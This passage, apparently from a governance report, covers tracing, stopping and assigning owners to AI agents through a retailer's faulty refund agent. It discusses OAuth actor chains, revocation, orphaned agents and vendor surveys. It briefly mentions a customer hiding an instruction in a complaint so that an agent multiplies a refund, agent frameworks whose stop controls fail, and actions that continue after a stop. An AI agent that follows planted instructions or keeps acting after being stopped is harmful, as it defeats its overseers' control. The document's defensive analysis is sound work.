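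Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation and distinguish it from impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Lena and the payments system cannot tell the agent from her. A request with a subject token and no actor token can only produce impersonation. Even when a program sends both, the server's policy determines whether it issues a combined token. The retailer could therefore adopt the standard and still have logs in which Lena appears to make every payment herself. South argues that agents should always use delegation so that they can be distinguished from the people they represent.

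When the refund agent starts the payments sub-agent, a second exchange extends the chain. The sub-agent's token now contains:

- Lena as the subject
- the payments sub-agent as the current actor
- the refund agent as an earlier actor, nested inside the current actor's claim.

A longer chain would have more layers, with the first actor in the innermost one.

#### Earlier actors are for information only

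RFC 8693 requires a system that receives such a token to base its access decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only" and must not affect the decision. The payments system therefore doesn't have to evaluate every program further up the chain.

It also creates a gap. Suppose Tom suspends the refund agent at 10:09, just after the sub-agent receives its token. The token lists the suspended agent as an earlier actor, but a payments system that follows the standard cannot reject the payment for that reason. If Lena's account and the sub-agent are both in good standing, the payment goes through.

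The retailer can close the gap in two places. The authorization server can refuse an exchange if any agent in the chain is suspended, and can write the refund agent's €200 limit into the new token's own permissions, so that authority shrinks as it passes down the chain. The retailer can also put the session identifier in a top-level claim and have the payments system check that session's status before it pays.

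The nested list of actors is useful evidence for an investigator, but its quality depends on the servers that built it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking the list over successive exchanges. If an intermediate server uses impersonation, an actor can be missing from a token that has a valid signature. The paper proposes six profiles that vary in how much of the chain they disclose and how systems verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related lack of a common way to represent actors in different kinds of token.

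A signature from the sub-agent's side alone may not be enough either. A thief with its signing key could claim that the refund agent had authorised some other payment. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record such links between agents that different organisations run. When a sub-agent's key was stolen, only the design that also required the parent organisation's signature on each link rejected a false parent. The extra signature is probably worth the work when an outside company runs the sub-agent. Within the retailer, a registry that neither agent can edit gives much the same protection.

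### One token for the whole transaction

Each exchange under RFC 8693 produces a different token, which makes it harder to match up logs from several systems. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a short-lived token that stays the same throughout a transaction. It would work like this for the refund:

1. Lena's request reaches the retailer's systems with an ordinary access token.
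2. The program at the entrance sends that token to a transaction token service, with details of the request.
3. The service issues a signed transaction token. It contains a unique transaction identifier, Lena as the subject, the program that asked for the token, and the permitted purpose. It can also contain fixed details such as the order number.
4. Every program that handles the request checks the token and passes it on unchanged.

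An investigator can then search every system's logs for one identifier. The fixed details also prevent some errors. If the token contained a refund amount of €180, the sub-agent could not raise it to €280 without causing a mismatch. But the token would also protect an amount that was wrong from the start.

Because the token doesn't change, it can't show every program it passed through. Each program has to log the identifier, and the trace is incomplete if any program doesn't. A program may request a replacement token with narrower permissions from the service. The service then has to preserve the list of programs that requested tokens, but the draft doesn't specify how.

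The draft also forbids programs from logging complete tokens, since anyone who could read the log might reuse one before it expired. Programs may log either a hash of the token (a short fingerprint that cannot be turned back into the token) or the token's contents without the signature. Those contents may still include personal data, such as the requester's internet address.

Transaction tokens are valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules. If the retailer used an outside payments company, it would need another standard to carry Lena's identity to that company. The draft recommends another unfinished IETF document for this, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*.

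*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the idea for AI agents. An April 2026 version on the IETF website adds an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that set it to work. An agent that operates independently may omit the principal field. The nightly refund run could therefore carry a valid token that identified no human, and the retailer would have to find Priya through the agent register.

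#### Status of the standards

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each version is valid for at most six months. When a working group adopts a draft, it takes on the work, but the text can still change.

| Document | Status | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Published as a Proposed Standard | January 2020 |
| Transaction Tokens | Working group draft. The group had reached consensus by August 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December | Version 11, 30 July 2026 |
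| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | Working group draft | Version 17, 19 July 2026 |
| Workload identity architecture (WIMSE) | Working group draft | Version 8, 6 July 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual proposal | 15 June 2026; this version expires on 17 December |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents (Raut) | Individual proposal, for information | 12 May 2026 |
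| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual proposal | 30 April 2026; this version expired on 1 November |

Token exchange is the only one of these a retailer can treat as settled. A company that builds on an individual proposal should expect to change its software later.

### Tracing the €180 refund

The customer's bank queries the refund in December. By then Lena has handled hundreds of other complaints, and the sub-agent's process ended months ago. The retailer traces the payment as follows:

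1. Find the payment in the payments system and read its session identifier, S-302.
2. Open S-302 in the session registry. It belongs to the payments sub-agent, started at 10:09, and has S-301 as its parent.
3. Check the link. The log of S-301 should contain an instruction at 10:09 to start the sub-agent, and the earlier actor in the payment's token should be the refund agent. If either is missing, stop and investigate the mismatch before blaming anyone.
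4. Open S-301. It belongs to the refund agent, AG-0147, and has no parent, so it is the top of the chain. Its initiating user is Lena.
5. Look up AG-0147 in the agent register as it stood at 10:10 on 9 September. The accountable owner at that time was Priya, who had held the role since 1 March.
6. Compare the amount at each step. Lena asked the agent to settle a complaint about a missing lampshade, and the order record gives its price as €18. The refund agent's instruction to the sub-agent was to pay €180.

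Step 5 needs the register's dated history, because Priya may have changed jobs by December. Her successor may have to deal with the bank, but only Priya can explain the checks in place in September.

The last step is to separate the people's roles. Lena started the run, but her request was reasonable and she didn't choose the amount. Tom can look for the fault in version 14 of the refund agent, where the price gained a zero. Priya has to explain why the agent could pay ten times the value of an item without a check against the order record. An investigator who stopped after identifying Lena as the initiating user would have learned very little about the cause.

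A trace from outside the retailer is much harder. A customer who received an abusive message from an agent might not know which company ran the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for agents that use a model hosted by an outside vendor. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive signal in content that the agent will read. The vendor then searches its session logs from a narrow period for that signal to find the account responsible. The method needs the vendor's cooperation and an agent that is still active. It identifies only the account, so the initiating user and the owner would have to be found in the account holder's own records.

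### Stopping a session and its descendants

Now suppose Lena notices the wrong amount at 10:12, twelve minutes into the run, and presses "stop". The sub-agent may still be active, and the refund agent may be about to start another. The retailer's systems should take these steps:

1. Mark S-301 as "stopping". From this moment the authorization server issues no new or renewed tokens under it, and the refund agent cannot start more sub-agents.
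2. Search the registry for sessions with S-301 as their parent, then for the children of those sessions, and so on until a search finds none. Here the only descendant is S-302. Mark it as "stopping" too.
3. Revoke both sessions' tokens, and have the payments system reject any request with either session's identifier.
4. End both running processes.
5. Look for work that other systems have already accepted, such as a second €180 payment in a queue. Cancel it where possible, and record anything that has already gone through.
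6. Change each status to "stopped" only after every system involved has confirmed. If one doesn't answer, record the status as "unknown" and keep checking.

The order of the first two steps matters because if the software listed the descendants first, the refund agent could then start another sub-agent that would not be on the list.

Steps 3 and 5 are necessary because ending a process doesn't cancel the actions it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the first token and sees the local process exit. All three signals are accurate, but a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker on another machine can still act on it. In the refund case, the second €180 could leave the retailer's account after Lena's screen showed that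 the agent had stopped.

Zhu and Wang used a simulated late action to test several ways of stopping an agent. The action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the original authority. It was rejected in two runs that withdrew the authority and also blocked the action at the receiving system. The test used no outside providers, so it shows how the method works, but not how it would perform with real ones. They acknowledge that nobody can prove a full stop if an outside system offers no way to query, block or confirm its pending work.

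The retailer shouldn't rely on the agent's own software to stop the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the stop controls in six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably prevent further actions.

Stopping too much is also a risk. *xChk* (2026) describes a working system in which deleting a parent agent revokes all its descendants and their keys. That is a sensible response to a compromised agent, but too broad for one bad refund. If the finance department also used the payments sub-agent, revoking it would stop payments to suppliers. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires a system to withdraw a particular delegation and leave an agent active if another valid chain still authorises it. The retailer gets a similar result by stopping sessions S-301 and S-302 and leaving finance's sessions running.

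None of these steps recovers the first €180. The retailer has to ask the customer or the bank for the difference of €162.

### How long a stopped session can keep paying

Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. This is fast, and it works when the issuer is offline. But as *Provable Authority* (2026) explains, neither a signature nor an expiry time shows that nobody has revoked the credential since its issue. Until it expires, a token checked in this way remains usable for:

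remaining time = issue time + lifetime − stop time

For Lena's stop at 10:12, this gives:

| Token | Issued | Expires | Works after the stop for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, refund agent | 10:00 | 11:00 | 48 minutes |
| 60 minutes, sub-agent | 10:09 | 11:09 | 57 minutes |
| 5 minutes, renewed on schedule | 10:10 | 10:15 | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes, renewed just before the stop | 10:12 | 10:17 | 5 minutes |

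A 5-minute token can therefore work for at most 5 minutes after the stop, provided the server refuses to renew it. A faulty agent that could refund any order and paid out €200 a minute could lose €9,600 in 48 minutes, compared with €1,000 in five. Narrow permissions also limit losses. The sub-agent's authority in S-302 covers one payment on one order, so if the payments system enforces that limit, the token can't authorise another payment after the first €180, however long it lasts.

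In the table's second row, the sub-agent's token outlasts the refund agent's by nine minutes, although the sub-agent's session should end at 11:00. RFC 8693 allows this because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the old token doesn't revoke the new one unless the organisation builds that feature itself.

Token exchanges can also lengthen the short delay between a stop and the end of access. Suppose a program exchanges a 5-minute access token issued at 10:12 for a 5-minute transaction token at 10:16:59, just before the first one expires. The new token works until 10:21:59, almost ten minutes after the stop. The transaction token draft permits the new token to outlast the old one. It also lets the service check whether someone has revoked the old token, but doesn't require it to. The retailer should require that check, or make each new token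 expire no later than the old one.

#### The cost of a faster stop

Shorter token lifetimes mean more renewals. With 1,000 sessions running at once, 60-minute tokens need about 17 renewals a minute and 5-minute tokens need 200. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests 5-minute tokens with forced renewal but warns that they slow transactions. In its design for stopping any branch of a delegation tree, the delay grows with the tree's depth.

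The payments system could instead check the registry before every payment. A stop would then take effect almost at once, but if the registry went down, the retailer would have to either refuse all refunds or pay them without a check. As a compromise, *Provable Authority* suggests limiting how old the information used in each check can be, depending on the risk. The retailer might accept a two-minute-old status for a €10 refund but require a live check for a €180 one.

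*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another design, "heartbeat" credentials, which a sub-agent can use only while its parent agent regularly proves that it is still active. If the refund agent had to send this proof every minute, a sub-agent would lose its authority about a minute after the refund agent stopped. However, a brief network fault could also stop legitimate payments.

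### When the agent and the person look the same

Everything so far assumes that the agent has its own identity. Suppose Lena instead installs a general-purpose assistant on her work laptop and lets it use her login to the refund page. The payments system records that Lena logged in at 10:00 and refunded €180 at 10:10. There is no agent session to find, because the system recorded the assistant's actions as Lena's.

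In *Back to the Future*, NIST describes it as common and convenient for people to give an agent their own credentials, or to run it locally with access to everything their user account can reach. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular party took an action, so that they cannot credibly deny it. If Lena said the assistant had entered the wrong amount, the retailer could not tell from the payments log whether she was right, and might blame her for the assistant's error or excuse one she had made herself.

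Better tokens only partly solve the problem. NIST notes that a static API key, a fixed code that a program presents to use a service, works for anyone who obtains it. Some newer tokens require the holder to prove possession of a matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. This requirement doesn't help if Lena deliberately gives the assistant access to everything on her laptop, including the private key.

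A separate account for the assistant, with its own permissions, would restore the distinction. NIST also suggests running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and programs they can reach. The retailer could keep Lena's login outside it. These restrictions make the assistant less convenient, and NIST acknowledges that local agents are harder to manage from a central list. If the approved agent is much more trouble to use than a private one, some clerks will probably keep sharing their logins.

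### Authority and intent

A complete chain shows that each party had authority to do what it did. Lena was allowed to start the refund agent, the agent was allowed to refund up to €200, and the sub-agent was allowed to pay €180 on order 9043. The signatures are all valid and the payment is within every limit, but nobody wanted the customer to receive €180.

The same chain would result if a dishonest customer had hidden an instruction in the complaint to multiply the refund by ten, or if Lena had asked for €180 to help a friend. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs the session's content as well as its structure. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to log what the agent received, which tools it used, the values it gave them, what they returned, and the agent's stated reasoning, including plans it rejected. The order record and the complaint would be the most useful evidence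 here. The agent's stated reasoning can help, but the model generated it, and it may not describe what caused the error.

Booth and colleagues ask how organisations can log agents' intent as well as their actions in a form that others can verify, and how they can trace an action to a human's authorisation. A signature can prove that the text of Lena's request is unchanged, but not that she understood what the agent would do with it.

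### Missing and altered records

The agent's software often writes the logs. It may fail to write an entry when it crashes, and someone who gains control of the agent may delete entries. The retailer should therefore have the authorization server and the payments system keep their own records, which the agent has no permission to change.

A tamper-evident log makes alterations visible. In one common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If somebody changed €180 to €18 in the log, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An attacker who controlled the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so the retailer needs to store a recent hash somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

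Such a log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the retailer has to compare independent sources. If the payments system shows 412 refunds on 9 September and the session registry accounts for only 409, three refunds came from unrecorded runs. The cause could be a logging fault, a clerk's private assistant or a stolen key.

Logs also create risks. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs may contain sensitive inputs and become a target for attackers. The refund agent's log would include customers' names, addresses and complaints. The retailer could keep the basic session records for as long as a bank can dispute a payment, and delete the full text of conversations sooner. If it had deleted Lena's request before the bank's query in December, the trace would still lead to Lena and Priya, but the retailer might no longer be able to explain the extra zero.

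## Agents whose owner is missing

An investigator can trace the €180 refund to Priya Nair because the refund agent has an accurate entry in the retailer's register. Many agents have no entry, or have one whose owner field is blank or outdated. Others have an owner but no longer do any work. These conditions are easy to confuse, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

### Four conditions

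| Condition | What is wrong | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Nobody ever entered the agent in the register | A clerk's own agent for sorting complaints |
| Registered without an owner | The agent has an entry, but the owner field is blank | An invoice-matching agent that a scan found |
| Orphaned | The recorded owner has left or changed jobs, and nobody has taken over | The refund agent, if Priya resigns |
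| Dormant | Nobody uses the agent, but it keeps its access | A chatbot from last year's Christmas trial |

An agent can be in more than one of these conditions. The Christmas chatbot is dormant whether or not its owner still works for the retailer. The refund agent could be orphaned and still pay hundreds of customers a day, so a search for idle agents would miss it.

An unregistered agent often starts as a convenience. A clerk opens an automation tool that the retailer already pays for, describes how she wants complaints sorted, and clicks "allow" when the tool requests access to the support mailbox. The tool stores an access token and the agent starts sorting. The clerk never had to ask Tom Weber or the security team, so nobody registered the agent.

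Agents tend to lack a recorded owner when a company builds its register after deploying them. When a scan finds an account that reads invoices, for example, the software records the account's name and permissions. The security team emails three departments, and each replies that another runs the agent. The owner field stays blank because the agent works without it.

An agent becomes orphaned when the company's process for departing employees doesn't cover the agents they own. If Priya resigns, the IT department closes her email and login, but the refund agent keeps running because it has its own account and key. If the agent used Priya's login, it would stop when her login was closed. A separate identity makes an agent's actions traceable but removes this accidental cut-off, so the retailer needs a deliberate way to stop the agent. A move to another department is even easier to miss. If Priya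 transferred to wholesale, her account would stay active and the register would still name a current employee, but she would no longer run customer support.

The retailer could also lose Tom. In *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, Mousicos (2026) warns that colleagues may not understand the workflows a departing expert built, and recommends having one or two backup experts. A backup engineer could take over Tom's work but could not make Priya's decisions.

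Dormant agents are often left over from trials. Borah (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, describes a support agent that got its token from an existing role during a two-week pilot. The agent needed to look up one customer at a time, but the token could read the whole customer table. After the pilot, the agent stayed in use and kept its access. If staff had stopped using it, they would probably still have left its access in place, because removing it takes work and might break something.

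### How common these conditions are

Security vendors produced or paid for most of the available figures. Arrakis Security and Entro each examined their own customers' systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports on the Arrakis study in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, and Cabra summarises the Entro study in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a survey of technology executives.

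The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, ran three more surveys for vendors. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the one for Aembit. The CSA (2026) also published one for Token Security, and *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (CSA, 2026) reports the one for Oasis Security.

| Study | Sample | Date | Vendor's role |
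|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, reported by Pogorelec | Thousands of agents in customers' live systems | 12 weeks; reported in October 2026 | Did the analysis |
| Entro, reported by Cabra | 27 million non-human identities | First half of 2025 | Did the analysis |
| Gravitee | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents | Published in 2026 | Commissioned the survey |
| Baron, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, online | January 2026 | Paid and helped write the questions |
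| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, online | January 2026 | Paid and helped write the questions |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Oasis Security | 383 IT and security professionals, online | August and September 2025 | Paid and helped write the questions |

#### Dormant and unknown agents

Arrakis found that about 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. The 180-day figure is better evidence of abandonment because it excludes agents with quarterly tasks, such as preparing accounts, although it could still include those that run once a year.

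About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that worked from outside the company. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and without a signature the program can't verify who sent the request. If "dormant" here means 60 days without a run, roughly 19% of enabled agents were idle but could be started by an outsider, and would run with all their stored access.

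Arrakis's chief executive told Pogorelec that nobody removes unused agents because "in most companies nobody owns it". That may be true, but the percentages measure activity and access, not how many idle agents lacked an owner.

In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. In the press release's headline, this became 82% of enterprises that "have" unknown agents. That is a different claim, because some companies may have registered the agents they found, and some of the other 18% may not have looked. Unknown agents were most often found in internal automation and scripting tools (51%) and platforms built on language models (47%). Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

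In the same survey, 68% said they were highly confident they could see their agents. Executives seem less sure. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of the 300-plus security leaders surveyed could confidently say where their agents were. Okta sells identity software, so it too has an interest in the result.

#### Missing owners

Baron reports that 9% of respondents, about 20 people, had no clear owner for agents' identity and access. The survey question was about which team decides how agents log in and what they can access, so a company could name its security team and still have no individual who is responsible for any particular agent.

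Respondents also said who is responsible when an agent does something unintended: 28% chose security or IT teams, 25% chose development or engineering teams, 18% chose business or product owners, and 15% were unsure. The retailer's choice of a business owner, Priya, therefore appears uncommon.

In the Oasis survey, 51% of respondents named unclear ownership or accountability among their most significant difficulties. This is compatible with Baron's 9%, because a company may have an owner for most of its agents and still have trouble with the exceptions. In the Oasis survey, 78% also had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, which would help explain the exceptions. None of these figures is a count of agents without owners.

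#### Shared credentials and the 144-to-1 ratio

Otsuka and colleagues open their review of agent identity with three figures, one of which is Entro's ratio of 144 non-human identities to each person. That ratio covers all non-human identities, not just agents, so it is a poor guide to the number of agents. Borah gives a ratio of more than 50 to 1 "in many enterprises", so the figure evidently depends on whose systems a vendor examines and what it counts.

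Entro found that 7.5% of the machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old. The median employee stays in a job for 3.9 years, so the people who created many of those accounts have probably left.

Otsuka and colleagues take the other two figures from Gravitee's 2026 report on agent security. They write that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Gravitee's press release describes the survey of 750 executives but includes neither number, so some of the 750 may not have answered both questions.

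In Baron's survey, 36% of respondents reported dedicated identities and 43% reported shared service accounts. Respondents could give several answers, so one company could be in both groups. Otsuka and colleagues present the 21.9% and the companies that share credentials as separate groups, which might explain some of the gap between 36% and 21.9%. Both surveys suggest that sharing is common. A shared account prevents people from tracing an action, and it is also hard to retire because closing it for one abandoned agent stops all the others that use it.

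#### What vendor-funded surveys can show

These numbers often change as people repeat them:

- Gravitee's press release gives 47% as the share of agents that companies do not monitor or secure. Otsuka and colleagues give 47.1% as the share that companies do. The press release also estimates that more than 1.5 million of 3 million agents are ungoverned, which fits the second version better, since 52.9% of 3 million is about 1.59 million.
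- Mukhija and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Human Identity*, write that 51% of organisations reported no clear ownership for AI identities. This appears to be the Oasis survey's list of difficulties, restated as a fact about the organisations.
- Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, write that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish human from agent activity. In Baron's survey, 68% could not do so "very clearly". The looser wording already appears in the survey's own summary.

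The CSA results are reasonable evidence that security staff in many companies keep finding agents they didn't know about, even though a vendor funded the survey. Comparisons within one survey are also useful, because the same group reported both high confidence in its visibility and a lot of surprises.

The surveys cannot establish how common the problem is across all companies. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer surveys about them, and a sponsor that sells a remedy has helped choose the questions. Respondents also can't report unregistered agents they haven't found. Studies of customers' systems don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only companies that bought the product, and a few large customers could account for most of the agents. None of the figures above compares harm at companies that name owners with harm at companies that don't.

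### An old test application at Microsoft

A breach that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 shows the harm that leftover access can cause. It involved an ordinary software application and happened before companies used agents widely.

In late November 2023, a Russian state-backed group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard tried common passwords on accounts in an old test environment and got into one that lacked multi-factor authentication. The attackers then took over a legacy test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to grant the new ones full access to mailboxes. They took emails from senior leaders and from staff in the cybersecurity and legal teams, among others. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024.

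In its account of the breach, Microsoft does not say whether the test application had an owner, and it may have had one who never questioned its privileges. The breach is therefore evidence that old, powerful access is dangerous, but it doesn't establish that naming an owner would have prevented it. Microsoft later advised other companies to audit the privileges of all their identities, and to look harder at privileges held by identities that are unknown or no longer in use.

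### Remedies and how they fail

#### Discovery scans

The main remedy for unregistered agents is a discovery scan, which searches a company's cloud accounts, identity systems and automation tools for agents. The scan can easily miss an agent that uses an employee's login, because the agent's activity looks like the employee's. Short-lived agents are also hard to catch. One vendor's chief executive points out that an agent that exists for a minute will not appear in a quarterly review (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). To find short-lived agents, the retailer should look for the deployment that starts them.

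Finding an agent doesn't make it safer, because it still has the same broad permissions. Borah, who works for the security vendor Akto, argues that most programmes stop once they have an inventory, because a growing count looks like progress. Identifying an owner and a purpose for each agent means negotiating with other departments, which is slower and harder to present as progress.

The company then has to decide what to do with the agents it finds. Otsuka and colleagues warn that blocking every unregistered agent drives employees with legitimate uses to tools that the company's logging and policies don't cover. The retailer could instead give the clerk with the complaint-sorting agent two weeks to register it, and limit the agent to reading the mailbox in the meantime.

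#### Automatic transfer to a manager

When an owner leaves, software can quickly replace their name in the register with their manager's, as Microsoft's Entra does by default for sponsors. But the manager may not know that the agent exists, and if several managers leave in turn, their agents move up the organisation until one executive owns dozens. A search for blank owner fields won't find these agents because each one still has a named owner.

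A transfer works better as a short-term assignment. The manager could have 14 days to accept the agent, find it another owner or shut it down.

#### Periodic confirmation

The retailer can regularly ask every owner whether they are still responsible for the agent and whether the business still needs it. This can catch a job change that the personnel system didn't pass on. It fails if owners click "yes" without thinking or leave soon after confirming. If Priya confirmed her ownership on 1 March 2027 and left on 30 April, the next annual request would be ten months away.

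Questions that require some knowledge of the agent are harder to answer carelessly. The retailer could ask Priya roughly how much the agent refunded last month and what its largest permitted payment is. An owner who can't answer either may still be the right person, but needs a briefing before confirming.

#### Access that expires

Expiry is the best remedy for dormant agents because it works even when everyone has forgotten them. It fails if an administrator renews 200 agents at once or somebody writes a script to renew them.

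It also fails if the date exists only in the register. Arrakis found that 19% of agents used non-expiring keys and tokens stored in the agents' own configurations. The retailer would have to replace each of these credentials with one that the issuing system will stop accepting on the chosen date.

#### Suspension when nobody answers

Mukhija and Gupta advise companies to give every agent an owner and a purpose, and to disable agents that nobody claims. Suspending an agent can also help find an owner, since the people who depend on it will soon complain.

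The people who complain are often users, though, and may have no authority over the agent. If the agent is seasonal, complaints may not come until the week the company needs it. Waiting for complaints would be reckless with an agent that orders medicine for a pharmacy, so the company should first check what depends on the agent and assign a temporary owner. In less dangerous cases, it can suspend the agent in stages, removing its power to make changes first and its read access later. It should not delete anything until it is confident that nobody needs the agent.

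A company also has to be able to suspend an agent promptly when someone orders it. It could list all its agents and still take weeks to disable one. Borah recommends measuring how long a stolen credential remains usable and practising the suspension procedure.

### Guessing an owner from activity logs

Software can suggest an owner by finding whoever uses or changes an agent most. For the refund agent, the logs would show Lena Ortiz starting many sessions and Tom changing the configuration. Priya might not appear at all, because she sets the refund policy in meetings and has no reason to log in. The software would probably pick Lena or Tom, but neither can decide whether the retailer should give automatic refunds.

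If the software correctly guessed that Priya was the owner but entered her name without telling her, she would not know that she had to choose a deputy, check the agent's limits or respond to a renewal notice.

A person has accepted responsibility for an agent when she has seen its purpose, permissions and known faults, has the authority to stop it, and has acknowledged that she answers for it from a recorded date. She needn't have volunteered, since an employer can assign the responsibility like any other part of a job.

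Logs are still useful for finding people to ask. Lena may not own the agent, but she can name the manager who told her to use it. The register should mark a suggested owner as "proposed" until that person accepts. If every candidate refuses, the executive whose budget pays for the agent should take ownership or have it switched off.

### When Priya resigns

Suppose Priya leaves on 30 April and the retailer has not chosen her successor. On 10 May the retailer ends its policy of refunding delivery charges on late orders. Priya used to tell Tom about policy changes, and nobody has taken over that job. The agent therefore keeps refunding an €8 charge on 100 orders a day, which costs the retailer €800 a day.

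| Date in 2027 | Without an expiry rule | With access that expires on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 30 April | IT closes Priya's account. The agent keeps its own key and becomes orphaned. | The same |
| Monday 3 May | Lena starts refunds as usual. The register still names Priya. | The same |
| Monday 10 May | The policy changes, and the agent starts overpaying. | The same |
| Tuesday 18 May | Nothing happens. | A two-week notice goes to Priya's closed mailbox and to her deputy, who asks the executives to choose an owner. |
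| Tuesday 1 June | The agent keeps overpaying. | Nobody has accepted the agent, so the payments system rejects its key. Clerks pay refunds by hand. |
| Thursday 3 June | The agent keeps overpaying. | The new head of customer support reviews the agent, notices the old policy and accepts ownership. Tom corrects the instructions. |
| Friday 4 June | The agent keeps overpaying. | The agent restarts with a new key and a new expiry date. |
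| Wednesday 30 June | Finance finds the error in the quarterly accounts. | The agent is following the new policy. |

The rule shortens the period of overpayment from 52 days to 22 and cuts the retailer's loss from €41,600 to €17,600. It also makes more work for clerks, who spend 60 hours over the three days if they have to pay 240 refunds a day by hand at five minutes each.

If the deputy had clicked "renew for one year" on 18 May, the agent would have kept running under the old policy. The retailer could let a deputy extend access by a few days at most, and require an accepted owner for anything longer.

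A fixed expiry date helps here partly by luck, because it falls a month after Priya leaves. If she had renewed the agent for a year and then resigned the next day, it could have run without an owner for most of that year. The retailer should therefore also connect expiry to the owner's employment:

new expiry = the earlier of the existing expiry date and 14 days after the owner leaves or changes jobs

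For Priya, that date is 14 May. If access ended at the start of that day, the agent would overpay for only four days, costing €3,200. The rule depends on the personnel system reporting the owner's departure, so the retailer would need a separate end date for any contractor who owns an agent but isn't in that system.

Transferring the agent before Priya leaves would be better still. If she gives notice on 1 April, the retailer has a month to find someone with authority over refunds, even if only as a temporary owner. Koch and Wellbrock propose a one-page charter for each agent, stating its purpose, forbidden actions, owner and shutdown procedure. Priya could go through it with her successor, explain what went wrong with the €180 refund, and hand over any unfinished repairs. The successor would then be in place on 10 May to tell Tom about the new policy.

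## Owners who cannot control their agents

Even if Priya Nair stays at the retailer and the register is accurate, she may have to answer for a refund agent that she doesn't understand, can't change or has no time to supervise. The register will not show any of these problems, because its owner field is complete.

### Three conditions for fair accountability

Aristotle argued that people deserve blame only for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. This suggests that an agent's owner should be blamed only if they had the authority to control the agent and knew what it was doing. The owner also needs time to intervene, because an agent can do a lot of harm before anyone reads its log.

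| Condition | What the owner needs | How the retailer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of what the agent can do and how it has failed before, and prompt news of new problems | Ask Priya how much the agent could lose in a day |
| Authority | The power to refuse a launch, change the agent's limits and stop it | Have her order a shutdown on a Sunday, and time it |
| Time | Enough hours to supervise the agent, and enough warning to act before the harm is done | Compare the hours that reviews need with the hours she has |

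The register doesn't contain enough facts to tell whether Priya deserves blame for the €180 refund on an €18 lampshade. If Tom Weber warned her in June that no check compared refunds with prices, and she decided that adding one wasn't worth the trouble, the blame is fair. If Tom told her only that the agent had a €200 threshold, she had little reason to suspect the gap. If she asked for a check and the executives refused to pay for it, they should answer for that decision.

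An owner who lacks one of these conditions still has duties. Priya can tell the executives that she has no way to stop the agent, and if she stays silent for six months, she shares the blame for what follows. She also can't plead ignorance if she skipped the briefing. Aristotle likewise thought drunkenness was no excuse, because drunk people cause their own ignorance.

### The moral crumple zone

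Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human operator nearest to a complex automated system may be blamed when it fails, despite having had little control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish concludes that the operators knew something was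 wrong but had neither the information nor the authority to fix it.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft crashed about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on that aircraft model.

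Elish notes that the two junior pilots had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, and that manual skills weaken when automation takes over. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take control. If the handover goes badly, the rules leave only the pilot to blame.

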